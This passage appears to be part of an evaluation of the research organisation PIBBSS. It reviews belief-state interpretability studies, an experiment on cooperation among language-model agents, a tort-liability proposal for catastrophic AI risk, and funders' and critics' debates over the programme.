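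Another problem was that a belief state covering every possible situation in a text would need far more numbers than a network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, including Rosas (2026), trained transformers on a process made of five independent parts. Tracking every combination of the parts takes 242 numbers, while tracking each part separately takes only 10. The networks used about 10, including larger ones with room for all 242. Even when the parts were not fully independent, so that separate tracking made predictions worse, the networks tended to start by tracking them separately. This makes it more plausible that a large model could hold belief states about something as complicated as language, if language splits into parts in a similar way.

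The strongest evidence from large language models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., September 2026). The researchers gave six open-weight models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. After several thousand letters, most of the models predicted the next letter well, and linear maps recovered the correct belief states from their activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

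The team, which included Shai and Riechers, also tested whether the models use these belief states. When they altered activations in the later layers to encode a belief from a different sequence, the models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The finding goes well beyond the 2024 result, but a belief state includes the prediction for the next letter, and changing that part alone might explain the shift. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

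None of those strings was ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched, with support from Simplex, for similar shapes in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it processed normal web text. The search produced 13 candidate groups of features. If a group encodes a belief, its overall position should predict the model's next token better than any of its single features. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

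One candidate seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and Levinson could partly steer the model's writing with it. But it passed only on samples near the corners of the shape, where the model would be almost certain, and the second-person corner was hard to identify. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Researchers can now find belief states in large models when they have written the hidden process themselves, but they have much less evidence about ordinary text. An alignment researcher would also want to read a model's beliefs about, for example, whether someone is testing it, which these experiments did not attempt.

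### Cooperation among language-model agents

For his 2024 fellowship project, Aron Vallinder took a question from the study of cultural evolution. People often help strangers who can never repay them. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. Vallinder wanted to know whether language models would develop a similar norm.

He and Edward Hughes, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents, all running the same model, played a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair decided how much of its resources to give away, and the other received twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. Donors could see how their partners had recently treated others.

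At the end of each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations, so successful strategies could spread and change much as customs do.

The results depended heavily on the model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to punish others, the Claude societies earned even more, but the other two did not benefit. Results could also vary considerably between runs with the same model.

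All three models are now old, so their ranking is of historical interest. The more lasting point is that testing one agent alone might not reveal how a population will behave. The experiment is much simpler than real use, because each society contained copies of a single model and played one game with fixed rules, while real agents will deal with people and with other companies' models.

The game and the idea of selection across generations both came from the study of cultural evolution. Vallinder worked on the project as a PIBBSS fellow, but the fellowship may have changed little about his direction, since PIBBSS described the project as in line with work he was already doing. AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, accepted the work as an extended abstract.

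An earlier fellow, Ninell Oldenburg, had taken a different approach to social norms. In her 2023 project, simulated agents assumed that their society had shared rules, such as rules about property and payment for useful work, and tried to infer them by watching who complied and who didn't. Oldenburg was testing whether agents with different initial beliefs would settle on the same rules. She and Tan Zhi Xuan published the work at AAMAS in 2024.

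### Liability for uninsurable risks

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was a 2023 fellow. Tort law allows people to sue those who harm them, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. Under the usual standard of negligence, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult with advanced AI because it is unclear what reasonable care would involve. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if the company took reasonable care.

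Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets, no insurer could cover them, and there may be no court left to hear the case. Weil proposes charging companies for this risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had taken it. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but he would drop the requirement to show malice or recklessness.

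An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million, and a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected cost is $500,000 for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe. With ordinary compensation, the company expects to pay only the $500,000. It would not spend $20 million to halve both risks, because it would save only $250,000, even though society would benefit by about $50 million. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company's expected bill rises to $100.5 million. Halving the risks would then save the company about $50 million, so it would have good reason to spend the $20 million.

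The main difficulty is that this works only if smaller accidents happen first and are related to the catastrophe. If the company found a cheap way to prevent the $50 million accident without making a catastrophe any less likely, it would escape nearly all of the charge. Weil accepts that the connection matters, and would concentrate punitive damages on cases where the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also do most to prevent the larger one. He also favours compulsory insurance, so that companies could pay large awards.

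This improves the incentives, but it can't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself. Courts would also have to estimate a very small probability, and a tenfold change in that estimate would change the award in the example tenfold. A regulator deciding how much safety to require would face much the same uncertainty, so the uncertainty is not a reason to prefer regulation.

PIBBSS lists the proposal among its 2023 fellowship projects and reports that AI safety researchers received it well. Vox also covered it, but such attention is still a long way from adoption by a court or legislature. The paper is an unusual contribution to PIBBSS's aims because it doesn't study intelligent behaviour. Weil applied the established tools of his own field directly to AI companies, so he didn't need to translate concepts from one kind of system to another.

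### PIRAMID and artificial data

PIBBSS has since begun to do more research in-house. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) announced a division that applies statistical physics to interpretability. Its leaders include several former affiliates. Vaintrob runs the theory team, Andrew Mack develops interpretability tools, and Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist, works on artificial data for testing the theory and the tools.

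When an interpretability tool seems to find a meaningful feature inside a language model, researchers have no answer key to check it against. To address this basic problem, Brill's team has produced two papers that use percolation, the physics of how random links join points into clusters, to generate data with a known structure. At a critical density of links, clusters of many different sizes appear, which gives the data some of the hierarchy the team expects to find in natural data. Researchers can train a network on this data and see whether their tools recover the known structure.

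The belief-state experiments also relied on knowing the right answer in advance, and they didn't show how well the results would carry over to real text. A tool could pass every test on percolation data and still fail on a language model if the data doesn't resemble real text closely enough. PIRAMID has released the code to generate the datasets and plans to turn them into a public benchmark within a year of its launch.

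## What funders and critics have said

PIBBSS runs on donations, mostly from funders who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, gave $305,000 at the end of 2021 for a fellowship that had not yet begun. This was about a seventh of what the fund paid out in that round.

*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, explains the fund's decisions. Evan Hubinger assessed the application and recommended it mainly because so many good mentors wanted to take part. He worried that people with strong backgrounds in other fields but little connection to AI safety might leave after the summer. The fund made the grant partly to find out how well such a programme could retain them.

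Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, followed with $239,000 in March 2023. Its three grants for the 2025 fellowship came to about seven times that amount. The other main source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits evaluators to advise wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's first grant to PIBBSS through this process was $186,000, announced for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). PIBBSS does not appear among the fund's grants for 2024.

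| Funder | Outright grants | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 (2021) | None |
| Open Philanthropy | $239,000 (2023), $1,686,290 (2025) | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 (2023), $20,000 (2025), $82,000 (2026) | Up to $994,000 (2025) and $482,000 (2026) |
| Ryan Kidd | $25,000 (2024) | None |

The table may leave out some donors. It shows that funders have committed about $2.5 million outright, three quarters of it on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and up to $1.5 million more in matching pledges.

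Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about why it funded PIBBSS. It used the same sentence for its 2023 and 2025 grants, describing the fellows' research as being on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, although PIBBSS had changed its emphasis in between. The larger sum in 2025 might reflect satisfaction with earlier results, a more expensive programme, or both.

### The 2025 matching pledge

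Nearly all of the just over $1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for PIBBSS in 2025 was conditional on other donations. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn would match donations to PIBBSS dollar for dollar until 30 June 2026, so PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 from others to collect the full amount. The other $20,000 was an advance that the fund had awarded before the evaluators finished, so the round itself added no unconditional money.

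The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lets an organisation claim part of a pledge at the end of each quarter, if the claim is at least $10,000. Gifts from large foundations count, and so do gifts promised before the pledge, provided the money arrives afterwards, so even a fully claimed pledge wouldn't prove that the match had attracted $994,000 in new donations. The pledge is also not legally binding.

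Neither PIBBSS nor the fund appears to have published how much Tallinn paid. In November 2026 the fund still listed only the original maximum, so he could have paid anywhere from nothing to $994,000.

The recommendation also came from a small group. Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, and the three in the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 of the PIBBSS total. The six in the Main Track recommended only $12,000 for PIBBSS, compared with $289,000 for MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that its process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Its algorithm also gives extra weight to applicants who ask for matching. So at least one evaluator probably thought PIBBSS could use a lot more money, but most of the others may have disagreed.

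### What PIBBSS says it needs

On its Manifund page, PIBBSS published three budgets:

| Scenario | Cost | Operations | Average technical staff | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare bones | $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 |
| Main request | $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 |
| Upper bound | $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 20 in each of two years |

PIBBSS also estimated that an extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six. In January 2025 it preferred to spend small, unrestricted donations on more fellows. Its estimate that $20,000 buys a month of runway must cover only the most basic operations, because even the bare-bones budget averages $100,000 a month.

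One extra fellow also costs much less than the average. If PIBBSS spent all of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants on that summer's roughly 23 fellows, the average was about $73,000 per fellow. This estimate is rough because the number of fellows is uncertain and some of the money may have gone elsewhere. A donor deciding whether the whole programme is worthwhile should still use something closer to the average, which includes staff and other fixed costs.

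Gavin Leech, a researcher who commented on the page while the 2025 match was open, thought a lack of money was holding PIBBSS back. As far as he knew, it usually had less than a year of funding, even though its strategy was to back long-term projects in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly. He also wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety had often started through PIBBSS. Leech disclosed that he had volunteered on its admissions team, so he was not a neutral observer. His point about short-term funding is consistent with the gap in Survival and Flourishing Fund support in 2024, when the fellowship also had no closing retreat because of a tight budget.

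### Kidd's case and the comparison with MATS

Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024, the minimum the project needed to go ahead. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that for the field as a whole he preferred MATS's mix of technical research, which was about half basic (such as interpretability and agent foundations) and half applied (such as methods for overseeing and controlling AI). But MATS and the AI companies were already supporting applied work, so he thought it made sense for another organisation to specialise in the basic research they neglected.

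Kidd thought some of this research was unlikely to succeed. It might matter most if things turned out worse than he expected, for example if early AI systems couldn't help solve alignment or if AI capabilities suddenly jumped. It would also be more useful if advanced AI took longer to arrive, because researchers would have more time to develop the theory.

Kidd's other argument was that MATS mostly produces what it calls "Iterators", who are good at improving an existing line of research through experiments, but the field also needs "Connectors", who link theory with experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought a Connector ideally needed 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose people to suit its mentors' plans, which left participants less room to develop their own ideas.

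The comparison is less favourable to the PIBBSS fellowship than Kidd suggests, because the fellowship lasts only three months and also depends on finding a mentor. The affiliate programme fits his description better, but it has supported far fewer people.

Kidd cited Shai's belief-state research, Weil's liability proposal and Martín Soto's work on "logical updatelessness" as successes. Logical updatelessness is the decision theory question of whether an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before it worked out certain logical facts.

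He acknowledged that PIBBSS might have managed without his money, given its large budget and track record, but gave it anyway because major funders were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. That argument is weaker now, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round listed just over $1 million for Dovetail, which runs a comparable fellowship, and $203,000 for technical research at a network devoted to agent foundations.

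### The argument over interpretability

Besides his doubts about selection, Kidd feared that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. This might attract more funders, but he thought it would be a mistake, because the field needed a reputable home for "weird ideas".

A recent PIBBSS mentor who worked on interpretability replied that a little mainstream research would help everyone else. At a PIBBSS retreat, the mentor had seen experimenters pick up ideas from theorists and theorists learn what experimenters were observing. The mentor suggested that empirical researchers should make up 10 to 20% of a cohort, with about half of them working on interpretability.

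Ammann wanted a similar share, 10 to 15%, and said she would start to worry above 20%. She held this view because the early research had disappointed her. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing, and thought theorists need contact with experiments to decide what to work on next and to know whether they are making progress. She didn't want PIBBSS to reject every theory that had no test, but she did want the researcher to look for one.

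Ammann also described the gap she thought PIBBSS could fill. She applied to research the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to rate how close an invention is to practical use. An idea at levels 1 to 3 is still rough, while one at levels 5 to 7 has enough evidence to win support elsewhere. PIBBSS would help researchers get from the first stage to the second. Her main example was Shai's research, though she acknowledged that his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting them.

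Teixeira called the change an update to the founding vision. He argued that today's deep-learning systems can also stand in for future AI, probably more closely than brains or markets do, so long as researchers remember that future systems may differ. His argument is consistent, but it makes PIBBSS's approach much less distinctive, because most prosaic alignment research already relies on the same stand-ins.

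Teixeira added that his own taste shouldn't decide everything PIBBSS supports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre for agent foundations, had recently changed direction, and he saw a case for PIBBSS to host some theoretical work he wouldn't have chosen himself.

Kidd was right about the subject, since interpretability is now central to PIRAMID and the Toronto postdoctoral posts, but their physics-based methods are still unusual in the field. PIBBSS had also criticised mainstream interpretability in its funding appeal, arguing that researchers don't try hard enough to show their findings could be false and rely too much on the labels they give features. The study of ecosystems, markets and institutions, which made up much of the original programme's weirdness, has become less prominent.

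### Does good theory need quick feedback?

Adam Scholl, another participant in the discussion, questioned Teixeira's preference for quick feedback from current systems. He agreed that the founders of new scientific paradigms usually had some contact with evidence, but thought this contact often looked nothing like the normal practice of their time. He doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have said they depended on immediate feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them.

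Teixeira argued against the idea that researchers need long periods of philosophy before they can start experimenting, and he expected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the industrial technology around them. He also said the affiliate programme reflected his and his team's taste more closely than the fellowship, which was meant to take more varied risks.

The examples support part of each argument. Carnot studied steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company, so both had real machines in mind. But learning from existing machines is different from testing an idea every few weeks. Darwin spent about two decades on his theory before publishing it, so a programme that insisted on quick results could miss someone like him. However, a list of famous successes leaves out the theorists who worked alone for 20 years and were wrong.

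### Would anyone use the results?

Another commenter, whom a participant called James, doubted that basic research would be used even if it succeeded. He thought the leading approaches to alignment relied on AI improving gradually, because gradual progress makes the problem much easier. He therefore expected companies to use these easier methods whatever theorists discovered. The methods would probably work if progress was gradual, but if it was sudden, they would fail before anyone switched.

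He allowed for two exceptions. Researchers might find convincing enough evidence of a coming jump that companies would pause or change their plans. Or they might find a method so good that companies would prefer it even if progress stayed gradual. He considered both unlikely, though he didn't think this made the research worthless.

Kidd answered that the speed of progress mattered less to his decision than the arrival date of advanced AI. He described two situations in which agent foundations could help. In one, AI development stalls and researchers have time to design a highly reliable agent. In the other, people build AI systems that can help with alignment, halt work on anything more powerful, and use those systems to solve the remaining problems. Existing theory would then give the systems a starting point and help humans check their answers.

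Both situations depend on a long delay or a deliberate halt, so much of the objection still holds. PIBBSS itself had put significant weight on superintelligent AI arriving within about 3 to 15 years, which leaves little time for a new science to mature. The objection applies less to research that is useful sooner. Von Stengel expected basic research to inform work on near-future systems as well, and a court could adopt Weil's liability proposal without waiting for a theory of agents.

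### How independent the praise is

Kidd said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research. He preferred to defer to experts, and thought PIBBSS was well placed to provide that expertise. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, said he was generally deferring to Kidd. The decision therefore rested largely on trust in PIBBSS's own judgement, so Kidd's and Chen's support shouldn't count as two independent assessments of the research.

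Most of the other supporters had ties to the programme. Ammann was on the board, von Stengel had just run the fellowship, and Jan Kirchner, whose praise for one fellow's findings appears in the funding appeal, had been a fellow himself. They know PIBBSS well, but anyone who found it a waste of time had little reason to join in. Some of the praise predicted success instead of describing results. Abram Demski, a mentor, gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment.

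Later funding for work that began at PIBBSS is somewhat better evidence, because the researchers have to win it on their own record. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $647,000 in outright grants for Simplex, which Adam Shai co-founded. That is nearly eight times what PIBBSS received without conditions. But PIBBSS can't take all the credit for that either. The fund also reports that a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research" in the second half of 2023, before the first PIBBSS affiliates started. If this was Adam Shai's project, as seems very likely, he had another source of support and might have pursued the research without PIBBSS, though perhaps more slowly.
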